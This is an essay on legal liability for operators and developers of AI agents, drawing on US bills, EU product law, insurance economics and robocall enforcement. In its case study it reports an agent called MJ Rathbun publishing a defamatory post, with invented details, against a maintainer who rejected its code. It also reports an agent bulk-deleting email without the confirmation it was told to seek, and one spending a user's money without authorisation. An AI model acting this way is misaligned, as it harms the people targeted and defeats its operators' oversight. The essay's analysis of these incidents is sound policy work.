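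Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers.

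An operator's criminal liability would depend on whether a court assessed recklessness by the operator's conduct or the agent's behaviour. If the court looked at the agent's behaviour, an operator who knew only that it was running an agent could be guilty, which would be close to strict liability with criminal penalties. Hawley described a narrower rule in an article before the announcement. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that rule, a shop that gave its purchasing agent sensible limits would not be liable even if the agent broke into a supplier's website. The narrower rule is fairer, because a shopkeeper cannot find out whether a model can hack. Participants in the discussion that Keith reported likewise warned against inferring a developer's criminal intent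 from an agent's unlawful act.

The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the landlord or anyone an agent defames. Congress had not passed it by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed it. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs. Murphy would then be in the majority, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation.

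### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link in some cases, for example when the defendant refuses to disclose evidence.

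The directive makes manufacturers liable and, in some cases, importers and sellers. An ordinary deployer is not liable under it, but becomes a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, presents a product as its own under its name or trademark, or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The property firm would be a manufacturer if it built its invoice agent from a downloaded model. Raising the payment limit to $20,000 probably would not make it one, because the vendor designed the application to allow that change.

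Even a manufacturer would not owe the landlord his $18,000 under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. If the agent deleted a tenant's family photographs, the tenant might have a claim. The directive does not cover most mistakes by agents that pay, buy and book things.

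The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Both measures would have helped claimants sue deployers, but claimants would still have had to show fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. National law therefore still governs most claims against deployers. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists an Italian decree on liability under the AI Act among the developments of September 2026.

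The Law Commission of England and Wales is consulting until 14 January 2027 on similar changes to British product law. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Commission proposes treating AI systems as products however suppliers deliver them, and clarifying who is liable when a later update causes a defect. The second proposal matters for agents because a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight.

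### The case for strict liability on deployers

In negligence cases, courts examine how carefully a deployer runs its agent, but rarely whether it runs the agent too often. Suppose that even with every reasonable precaution, one action in 10,000 costs a stranger $5,000, an expected loss of 50 cents per action. If the deployer earns 40 cents per action, each action does more harm than good on average. Under negligence, the deployer owes nothing for these losses, so it has a reason to run the agent thousands of times a day. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of 10 cents per action, so it would stop or confine the agent to safer work.

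Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means for products that change every few months. A judge would not have to determine whether 7.2 seconds was long enough to review an invoice, or what an approver should have seen. The deployer could choose any mix of software checks, lower limits and human review, and would pay if that mix failed to prevent harm.

Operators may therefore still run agents unattended under strict liability. If reviewers cost more than the losses they prevent, an operator saves money by dismissing them and paying the victims. This is sensible where money can fully compensate the victim, but a poor result when an agent publishes a false accusation or shuts down a hospital's computers. A legislature that wants a person to prevent such harm has to require human sign-off as well.

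### Objections

A strict liability rule still has to define which harms count. If an agent finds the property firm a cheaper roofer, the old roofer loses business, but nobody thinks the firm should compensate him. An employer is liable for an employee's acts even if the employer was not careless, but normally only if the employee did something wrongful. The law could likewise make deployers pay for anything an agent does that would be wrongful if a person did it. Courts would then have to ask whether a careful bookkeeper would have paid the fraudster's invoice, which brings back part of the negligence inquiry. That question is still easier than judging whether the firm configured and supervised its software carefully.

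Segal's objection, that the person nearest the accident cannot see inside the model, is stronger under strict liability than under negligence, because a deployer that took every precaution would still pay for harm caused by a flaw in the model's training. The usual answer is that the deployer can raise its prices, insure, or buy a safer product, and that its demand for safer products will influence developers. A large bank could probably do this, but the nurse who sells restored lamps has little influence on a model company and may not be able to tell which of two agents is safer.

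Victims can also prevent some losses. If the roofer let criminals into his email account and they sent the false invoice from it, a rule that always made the firm pay would give him less reason to choose a better password. Most strict liability rules therefore reduce compensation when the claimant was careless. Losses that are too small to sue over are common and harder to deal with. An agent that overcharges 10,000 people by $20 each does $200,000 of damage, but few of those people would hire a lawyer.

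### Deployers who cannot pay

Steven Shavell's economics paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why liability has little effect on people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a sole trader runs an agent that maintains patient records for several clinics. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage, an expected loss of $50,000. A technician who reviewed its riskiest commands would cost $10,000 a year and halve the risk. Hiring the technician is worthwhile because it would prevent $25,000 of expected damage a year.

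But the trader can lose no more than the $100,000 she has. Her expected payment is $1,000 a year without the technician and $500 with one, so she would spend $10,000 to save $500. Shavell also pointed out that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take part in dangerous activities too often. If the trader earns $20,000 a year from the agent, she keeps about $19,000 after her expected payment, even though the work costs other people far more than it earns her.

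Let A be the deployer's assets, L the larger loss that the agent may cause, p its yearly probability, q the lower probability after a precaution, and c the cost of that precaution. The precaution is worthwhile for everyone together if

(p − q)L > c.

Under strict liability, a deployer who cares only about money takes it if

(p − q)A > c.

With the numbers above, the trader would hire the technician only if she had more than $2 million. Under negligence the condition is different, because a deployer who takes the required precaution owes nothing at all:

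pA > c.

She would then hire the technician if she had more than $1 million. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability for deployers with between $1 million and $2 million, provided courts know which precaution to require and can tell whether the deployer took it. Neither rule influences the trader with $100,000, but a recklessness offence might, because she can go to prison however little she owns.

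Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. A firm with $10 million could run its agents through a subsidiary with $100,000, and the subsidiary would face the same incentives as the trader. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay, but usually only when it has abused the arrangement.

### Compulsory insurance

If the law required the trader to insure the full $5 million, an insurer charging just enough to cover its expected claims would set her premium at $50,000 a year, or $25,000 with the technician. Spending $10,000 on the technician would then save her $25,000 in premiums. If her clinics would not pay enough to cover the premium and the technician, she would stop running the agent, which is the right outcome unless the agent benefits people who pay nothing for it.

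This works only if the insurer can tell whether the technician actually reviews the commands. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way and the trader saves nothing by taking care. Without insurance, taking care would at least have saved her $500, so compulsory insurance can make a careless deployer more careless. An insurer could reduce this problem by making the trader pay the first part of each loss, but she has only $100,000 to lose. It would do better to demand independent records of approvals, limits that a bank enforces, and tests with planted errors, like those an inspector might use.

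Insurers also have little accident history for agents, and a new model can make last year's claims data irrelevant. They worry more that many customers may have accidents at the same time. If 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of an accident each year and the accidents are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year. If they all use the same model and one flaw causes the accidents, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then receive 10,000 claims in a week.

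Keith reports that participants in the Washington discussion considered mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under the act, the operator of each large reactor buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors contribute to a shared fund. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, all licensed, so the government knows whom to bill. A shared fund would therefore suit a few large model developers better than 100,000 deployers. The act also limits the total that the industry must pay, and a similar limit for AI could leave victims of a very large accident without full compensation.

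A low minimum would defeat the purpose of compulsory insurance. Many American states require drivers to insure injuries for only $25,000 per person. If agent deployers had to insure $100,000, the trader could pay $200,000 in total, leaving $4.8 million of the clinics' losses uncovered. The law would also have to require the policy to cover what an agent does without review, since a general business policy may exclude losses from AI.

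### Uninsured drivers as a guide to evasion

Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance, but the Insurance Research Council, an insurers' research body, estimated that 14% of drivers had none in 2022. Its estimates for 2019 ranged from about 3% in New Jersey to 29% in Mississippi. The council estimates these rates indirectly, by comparing how often people claim on their own policies after an uninsured driver injures them with how often people claim against insured drivers.

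If deployers evaded insurance at the same 14% rate, 70,000 out of 500,000 would be uninsured. The share could easily be higher, because agents carry no visible number plate. Banks and vendors could lower it by refusing to connect an agent until its deployer had a valid electronic certificate. The uninsured would probably include many of the riskiest deployers, because they would face the highest premiums.

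In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Insurers fund it, and so, indirectly, do insured drivers. A similar fund for agents would pay people whom liability law cannot help. It would also let an authority estimate evasion as the American council does, by comparing claims on the fund with claims on deployers' policies. The estimate would be too low if victims often failed to realise that an agent had harmed them.

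### Bonds

Werbach would require a bond for his highest level of registration. A deployer can deposit the money itself or pay a guarantor, called a surety, to promise it. Unlike an insurer, a surety that pays a claim normally demands the money back from the deployer, so the deployer still has a reason to be careful as long as it has assets to lose.

A deposit large enough to change the trader's decision would be impractical. She would hire the technician only if she had more than $2 million at stake, so she would have to deposit at least another $1.9 million. If she could borrow that at 5%, she would pay $95,000 a year in interest to make a $10,000 precaution worth taking. A surety would charge less only if it believed she could repay what it paid out, which she could not do.

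Bonds are more useful for frequent, moderate losses. If the property firm deposited $50,000 with a bank, the landlord could collect his $18,000 without pursuing the firm's other assets, and an authority could collect its fines from the same account. But three such frauds would exhaust the deposit, so the law should suspend the agent's permission to operate until the firm tops it up.

### Making the developer pay what the deployer cannot

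Developers could also cover whatever a deployer cannot pay. If the trader's agent caused the $5 million loss, she would pay the $100,000 she has and the developer would pay the remaining $4.9 million. The developer's expected cost would be $49,000 a year without a technician and $24,500 with one, so it would gain $14,500 a year even if it paid for the technician itself. More realistically, it would refuse to let the agent run dangerous commands until the trader had hired someone to review them.

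Developers currently try to shift the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms do not bind victims. They only let the developer demand repayment from its customer, and a customer with $100,000 cannot repay $4.9 million. Shared liability would therefore still affect developers where deployers are poorest, but a developer could pass the whole cost to a solvent customer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill, has separate sections on developer and deployer liability and another part on "unconscionable liability limitations".

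The deployer is sometimes also the victim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation, and notes that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases. Strict liability for deployers would not compensate that user, because he would owe the money to himself, so he needs a claim against the developer.

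A developer's duty to cover the shortfall works best when the agent runs on the developer's own service, where the developer can monitor use and suspend accounts. The developer of a downloaded model can do neither, and Keith notes that responsibility is harder to establish after several parties have modified an open-source model. The duty might also lead developers to refuse small customers. A legislature could limit this by ending the duty once a deployer has adequate insurance, which would give developers a reason to check deployers' insurance certificates.

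The most workable rule for deployers would impose strict liability for listed harms and require insurance once an agent's permissions exceed a set limit. A nurse whose agent can refund $1,000 a month could remain liable only for negligence, but a trader whose agent can delete patient records could not. Hosted developers would cover the losses of uninsured deployers.

An authority could judge the insurance by comparing premiums. If a deployer that reviews its agent's riskiest actions pays the same premium as one that reviews nothing, the insurance compensates victims but gives deployers no reason to supervise. The authority should also count the judgments that remain unpaid after a year and check how many of the deployers who owe them had a valid certificate when the accident happened.

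## Reaching hobbyists, anonymous operators and operators abroad

A victim with an unpaid court judgment at least knows who owes the money, but nobody has publicly named the person who ran MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that published an attack on a software volunteer in February 2026.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. The first of his four posts on the case, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), explains that AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, so it required a human who understood the changes to stand behind any new code. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement anyway. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source tool that lets people run agents on their own computers and connect them to email, messaging and other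 services. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post about him (Willison, 2026).

The agent's post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The agent had searched his past code and personal information, and it mixed invented details with the facts. Shambaugh had in fact reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than the work would have taken. The project later found the improvement too fragile to use, so it would have refused the code from anyone. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw still took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then had to retract an article about the affair because it included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him.

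In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used public activity records from GitHub, the site where the project shares its code, to show that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator's account, quoted on The Shamblog, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything the agent did. The agent set its own reminders to find projects, submit code and answer comments. When it reported a comment, the operator usually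 replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which applied only if the experiment had "personally harmed" him.

The operator also published the instruction file that defined the agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be "an asshole". It did not call for attacks on anyone. OpenClaw's standard version of this file invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared.

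### How far the operator was involved

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He put the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent at 5%. He cited three pieces of evidence for the first explanation: the 59 hours, several long posts that followed each other too quickly for a person to have written them, and the contrast between their polished style and the operator's spelling mistakes. The agent also attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone who enjoyed provoking people were behind it.

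These are a victim's personal estimates, though he examined the evidence against his own view with some care. The operator's account remains unverified. The operator had a reason to play down their own part, and could have invented the instruction file or messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. The activity record shows that software was running, but not whether anyone typed an instruction during that time. The operator's central denial is also unclear, because one line reads "I did tell it what to say", probably a slip for "did not".

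### What remains of a $100,000 fine

Before a penalty can affect an operator like this, somebody has to notice the harm and link it to an agent. An authority then has to link the agent to a person, have legal power over that person, and impose a penalty that leaves them worse off.

Shambaugh noticed the harm at once because the agent posted the link under his refusal. If it had emailed the same text to an employer considering him for a job, he might never have found out. Linking the post to an agent was also easy, since MJ Rathbun didn't hide that it was one. But the agent wasn't traced to its operator. *Incident 1373*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the deployer as unknown.

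Losses at each step add up quickly, as some invented rates show. Suppose operators commit 1,000 breaches of a rule that carries a $100,000 fine. People notice 10% of them, or 100. The authority traces half of those to a person, which leaves 50, and has power over half of these people, which leaves 25. A fifth of the 25 pay, so it collects five fines. The expected cost of a breach is

$100,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $500.

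If reading an agent's posts before publication would take $600 worth of an operator's time a year, and not reading them leads to one breach a year, an operator who cares only about money will not read them.

Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the expected cost. If people noticed 40% of breaches and the authority traced all of those, the expected cost would rise from $500 to $4,000. Raising the fine to $1 million would bring the calculated cost to $5,000, but would not deter a hobbyist without the assets to pay. American regulators have learned from illegal robocalls that they can collect far less in fines than they order.

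A platform can act without knowing who the operator is. If 80 of the 100 noticed breaches could be traced to an account, platforms could close 80 accounts while the authority collected its five fines. Closing an account interrupts the agent and might alert an operator who had not been watching, though a determined operator would open another account the same day.

### Finding the person behind the account

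*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. A lawsuit needs a defendant, but in the United States a victim can sue an unnamed person and ask the court to make a platform hand over the account holder's details. Judges usually want to see a plausible claim first, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. Even then, the details may lead only to a disposable email address. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent's GitHub account then became inactive.

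12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, a commentary on the case, argues that regulators have no obvious way to control software on a private computer. It predicts that the debate will settle on the companies that supply the models, which might have to check their customers' identities as banks do. Such checks would have worked quite well against MJ Rathbun's operator. Switching between companies hid the agent's activity from each of them, but any of them could have named the operator if all had been required to check identities. Every honest customer would have to show a passport, but an operator who used a downloaded model or paid with a stolen identity would still escape the check.

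### The duties that applied in February 2026

Hardly any rule written for AI applied to the operator. Even if the operator lived in the EU, the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems and transparency had not yet taken effect. The Act's duty to train staff means little for someone without staff, and a hobbyist might not count as a deployer because the Act excludes personal use. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, counts OpenClaw agents among the general-purpose models whose providers must assess risks to fundamental rights. That seems mistaken, because OpenClaw connects a model to other software and is not itself a model. Any such duty would fall on the companies that built the models.

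The United States imposed no general federal duty on people who run agents, so ordinary defamation law was the most likely basis for a claim. A private individual normally has to prove a false statement of fact, harm and at least carelessness by the publisher. The agent's remarks about Shambaugh's ego were mostly opinion, which American law protects, so the invented details would have made a stronger case. Keith reported that panel participants thought liability was harder to establish when nobody intended what an agent did. Where California law applied, AB 316 would at least have stopped the operator from blaming the agent's autonomy. GitHub's terms also make whoever registers an account for software responsible for what it does.

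HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for a system that can produce such statements. If the law held operators responsible for the system, it would matter much less in court whether the 75% or the 20% explanation was right, but the operator would be no easier to find.

A licence would have mattered only if GitHub or the model companies had refused unlicensed agents. In that case the operator might not have bothered to apply, since OpenClaw was only weeks old and the agent was an experiment. If the operator had applied, an examiner would probably have found little wrong with the application. 12 Grams of Carbon calls the instruction file "a very tame configuration".

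A sign-off rule would address the problem more directly. Suppose the law required a person to read any post about a named individual before an agent published it. On the most likely explanation, the operator would then have seen the attack in time to stop it, which the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" prevented. If the operator had ordered the attack, they would have approved it, and if there was no agent, the rule would not have applied. On Shambaugh's odds, the rule would therefore have had at most a 75% chance of preventing the attack, even if the operator obeyed it. An anonymous operator could also have ignored it at little risk.

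Shambaugh asked for the history of the instruction file because a complete log could have shown which explanation was true. A duty to keep logs would not have prevented what happened, however. The log would also have been on the operator's own machine, and an authority cannot demand it from someone it cannot find. Each model company may have kept part of the exchange, and a court could in principle combine the parts if it knew which companies to ask.

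### Careless hobbyists and determined evaders

Some people who run agents at home are easy to reach. The nurse who sells restored lamps, for example, has customers, a bank account and a name on her parcels. Most hobbyists do not want to hurt anyone, but they may not understand what they have set up. OpenClaw's documentation includes security pages, yet Fortune (2026) reports an expert's view that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the issues.

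Even experts can make the mistake of relying on a written instruction to control an agent. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how a director of AI safety at Meta told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted her email in bulk without doing so. A model can fail to follow such an instruction. Software outside the model could have held the deletions until she approved them.

For careless users, such a hold should be the default. If OpenClaw kept every public post as a draft until somebody clicked "publish", many people would probably leave the setting alone, particularly if a one-sentence legal rule required it. OpenClaw's default file instead encourages agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. Some users would still switch the hold off once it annoyed them, as users of Anthropic's coding agent do with its permission checks. A hold only on posts about named people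 would interrupt users less often, so more of them might keep it.

The operator of MJ Rathbun understood at least some of the risks, because they isolated the agent from their personal data and split its work among several companies. These precautions protected the operator but not strangers. The operator was not obviously an evader, though, and a clear duty might have influenced them, since they eventually answered a public appeal and published the agent's instructions.

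A determined evader will remove any default, since anybody can edit open-source software. The evader could also falsely claim that an intruder had disguised what the agent was doing. Krebs on Security reports that a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed on the internet, and that an intruder who controlled one could hide messages from its owner or alter replies before the owner saw them. The owner could then approve something harmless on the screen while the agent did something else. To limit the use of this excuse, the law could make failure to secure the server a breach in itself.

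An authority should reserve its investigators for operators who evade the rules, and reach careless ones through the product they use and a few small, well-publicised penalties. It will be tempted to pursue the careless operators instead, because they use their real names and are much easier to fine.

### Operators abroad

The AI Act also applies to deployers outside the EU if the output of their system is used in the Union. For example, a contractor outside the EU who runs an agent that ranks job applicants for a company in Dublin will owe the high-risk duties once they take effect in December 2027. The aim, according to the Act's recitals, is to stop firms from avoiding the rules by sending such work abroad. The recitals refer to output "intended to be used" in the Union. It is less clear that someone in Berlin who reads MJ Rathbun's blog is "using" the agent's output in this sense. If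 matplotlib had accepted the agent's code, European programmers would certainly have used it, but speeding up charting software is not a high-risk use.

An authority can have jurisdiction over someone abroad without being able to enforce its orders against them. An Irish authority could write to the contractor, order them to stop and fine them, but courts generally do not collect a foreign state's fines unless a treaty requires it. The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but has no similar requirement for foreign deployers. Extradition is for crimes, usually ones that both countries recognise, whereas the Act's fines for deployers are administrative.

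Even a well-known company can resist a penalty from a foreign regulator. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, an option it would not have against a hobbyist who has no directors and uses a false name.

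If a victim sued in Germany over an attack by an American's agent and won damages, a 2010 US statute would bar American courts from enforcing the award, unless German law protected speech at least as much as the US Constitution does or the operator would also have lost in an American court.

An authority can do more to the people and companies around the operator. It can penalise the Dublin company for relying on an unlawful ranking, and the contractor would then lose a customer. It can order a platform with a European office to remove an illegal post, or ask the operator's home country for help. None of this punishes the operator, and a post that one site removes may reappear on another.

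Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a law article that tests five liability doctrines and finds that all fail when nobody can identify a developer or deployer. The article proposes registration, identification, proof of funds and suspension, partly modelled on the rules for ships and aircraft. The shipping rules reach foreign owners because a ship has to enter a harbour, where officials can detain it until somebody pays. A bank could similarly hold a trading agent's money, but an operator whose agent only publishes insults can move it to another host within minutes.

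## What robocall enforcement shows about cheap automation

The United States has been trying since 1991 to control robocallers, who often use false names or call from abroad. A robocall is an automatically dialled phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Like an AI agent, robocalling equipment lets one person contact far more strangers than they could alone. According to the *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, the wholesale price of a call to a US mobile phone is less than a cent a minute. Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the country cost 25 to 50 cents a minute. Providers have also introduced billing in six-second steps, so a million six-second calls cost at most about $1,000. If one call in 10,000 leads to a sale worth $50 to the caller, those calls bring in $5,000.

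The other 999,900 people each lose a few seconds, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. Some people lose far more. Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and scammers most often reached them by automated text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). About 90% of all robocalls, legal and illegal, appear to start in the United States, but a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, come from abroad.

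### Consent, fines and private suits

The main law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, requires callers to have the recipient's consent. A company needs written consent before it sends a recorded sales pitch to a mobile or home phone. The rules are looser for a school that announces a closure or a pharmacy with a reminder. Since 2003 people have been able to add their numbers to a national do-not-call list, which bars most live sales calls as well. The FTC, which manages the list, counted more than 258 million numbers on it at the end of fiscal year 2025. A later law bans spoofing (displaying a false caller number) with intent to defraud or harm someone.

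The FCC and the FTC can both seek fines. People who receive illegal robocalls can also sue for $500 a call without proving any loss, and a court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. People have a similar right to sue over repeated calls to numbers on the do-not-call list. In Krakauer v. Dish Network, a jury held Dish, a satellite television company, responsible for about 51,000 sales calls that one of its dealers had made to listed numbers. The jury awarded $400 a call and the judge tripled it, so Dish owed about $61 million.

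Parts of the 1991 law are outdated because they describe a particular technology. The law defines an autodialer as equipment that uses "a random or sequential number generator" to store or produce phone numbers. In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the Supreme Court held that a system without such a generator is not an autodialer, even if it automatically texts thousands of numbers from a stored list. By contrast, the FCC declared in February 2024 that the law's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices, so Congress did not have to amend it. A law on agents would probably last longer if it covered what the software does, such as making payments or publishing without review, rather than how it works.

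### Fines ordered and fines collected

In 2019 the Wall Street Journal used a freedom of information request to find out how much robocallers had paid in fines. The FCC had ordered $208.4 million in fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or about $33 for every $1 million, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues*. The fines ordered came from a few large cases. Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* (2019) points out that more than half of the total was a single $120 million fine on a man who had placed up to 98 million calls in three months.

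The FTC did better than the FCC. Fox News reported that since 2004 it had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion it had secured in robocall and do-not-call cases, or about 8%. One reason for the gap is that the FTC's figure mostly comes from court judgments, whereas the FCC cannot enforce its own orders and has to pass unpaid fines to the Justice Department. An FCC spokesman quoted in Harton (2019) also said that many of the agency's targets were individuals and small operations, so many of them probably had too few assets to pay.

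Collection has hardly improved at the FCC. Neither the agency nor the Justice Department collected any fines under the law on callers in 2024, the latest year with published figures. The FCC had by then referred ten unpaid orders to the department. Of the nine it referred between January 2018 and November 2023, the department actively pursued only two, because it often cannot find the callers or has more urgent cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024, the department won a $9.9 million court judgment against an Idaho man. The service lists this penalty as "recovered", but the FCC's report of no collections that year suggests that he had not paid. In another case, a company agreed to a $10 million penalty but did not have to pay because it had no money.

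The FTC had collected nearly $400 million by its latest report, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). We cannot tell whether its collection rate has risen above 8% without a matching total for what the agency sought. Dish agreed in 2020 to pay the federal government $126 million over telemarketing calls. If the FTC's total includes that money, this one solvent company accounts for almost half of the increase since 2019.

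### The car-warranty calls

Roy Cox had already faced a federal robocall case before he became part of the largest one. According to the telecoms news site Commsrisk, he settled in 2013, accepting a permanent ban from telemarketing and a $1.1 million penalty that was suspended because he could not pay. Aaron Michael Jones received a similar ban in 2017. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023), both were soon key participants in a network of companies in the United States, Panama and Hungary that found customers for sellers of vehicle service contracts. Commsrisk's *Chief Target of New US Robocall Crackdown Is American Banned from Telemarketing* reports that the authorities blamed the operation for 3.5% of all American robocalls since 2018.

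In the first three months of 2021, the network made about 5.19 billion calls to about 550 million phones. A recorded voice offered to extend the listener's car warranty, which the callers had no power to do. The calls displayed more than a million different numbers, chosen to match the listener's area code so that they looked local. Listeners who pressed 2 to opt out kept getting calls.

The FCC based its fine on a random sample of 33,333 calls, 36% of which had gone to numbers on the do-not-call list. It charged $9,000 for each sampled call, half of it for the false local numbers, for a total of $299,997,000. This was the largest fine in the agency's history, but it amounted to less than six cents for each call made.

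The calls had nearly stopped long before the FCC imposed the fine. On 7 July 2022, the agency announced its first measures against them and Ohio's attorney general sued many of the people involved. On 21 July, the FCC ordered all American phone companies to take immediate steps against the network's calls. Robokiller, a call-blocking company, counted nearly a billion warranty calls in June 2022 and fewer than seven million three months later. YouMail, another call-blocking company, measured a fall of about 80% by 20 July, the day before the order, so the earlier warnings to carriers, the Ohio lawsuit or both must have caused much of the 99% drop that the FCC attributes to its order.

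The FCC proposed the fine in December 2022 and received no payment or reply. It confirmed the fine in August 2023 and referred it to the Justice Department seven weeks later. The department has until August 2028, five years from the order, to sue. The FCC's report still lists the order among debts referred for collection and shows no money collected in 2024.

### What call volumes can show

Americans received about 4.9 billion robocalls in February 2019 and 4.2 billion in April 2026. The daily average fell by 20%, from 175 million to 140 million. This is weak evidence that enforcement worked, because volumes rose and fell in between, and the Congressional Research Service cites a consumer group's December 2025 report titled *Robocalls Hit 6-Year High*. The totals also include pharmacy reminders and other legal calls, so they can rise even if illegal calls do not.

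Callers can also switch to another channel. According to Robokiller, automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. An authority that counted only calls would have missed this increase.

Complaints measure the harm more directly, but they depend on people's willingness to complain. The FTC received more than 2.6 million do-not-call complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, more than the year before. Robocall complaints remained well below their 2017 peak. The agency attributes the decline to its lawsuits against internet phone companies and suppliers of dialling software, but people may also have given up reporting calls after years of seeing no result.

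These figures don't show how many calls there would have been without the fines. The warranty calls are better evidence that enforcement can reduce robocalls, because they nearly stopped within weeks of measures aimed at them. But no one had yet proposed the fine, so this is evidence for cutting off a caller's access to the network rather than for fines.

### The Supreme Court on FCC fines

In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the Constitution entitles defendants in such cases to a jury. AT&T and other mobile carriers then used the same argument against FCC fines for mishandling customers' location data, but lost eight to one on 4 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court found the fines constitutional because they are not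 binding. If a company doesn't pay, the Justice Department has to prove the whole case again to a jury. Until the department wins, the company owes no interest and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against it.

The FCC therefore keeps its power to issue fines, but the companies most likely to pay them now know they can hold off on paying. AT&T had paid its $57 million fine before challenging it. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay and risk a jury trial, although a trial is expensive and defying a regulator can damage a company's reputation. The ruling changes little for callers like Cox's network, which never answered the FCC.

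A federal agency that fined people who run agents could face the same limits. Congress could let the agency sue to collect its own fines, a power the FCC's chair requested for the FCC after the warranty case, according to Manatt's *FCC Reaches New Heights With $300M Robocall Fine*. Its cases would then not have to wait behind the Justice Department's other priorities, but the agency would need trial lawyers and still could collect little from people with no assets.

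### From callers to carriers

Some phone companies had helped the warranty callers. One told them it had "unlimited capacity" and helped them buy 500,000 phone numbers. Another advertised a service that changed the displayed number after every call, which made blocking numbers useless. Congress had begun to shift the burden to carriers with the TRACED Act of December 2019, which mainly required them to identify, trace and block illegal calls. The act also increased penalties for callers and gave the FCC up to four years to bring a case.

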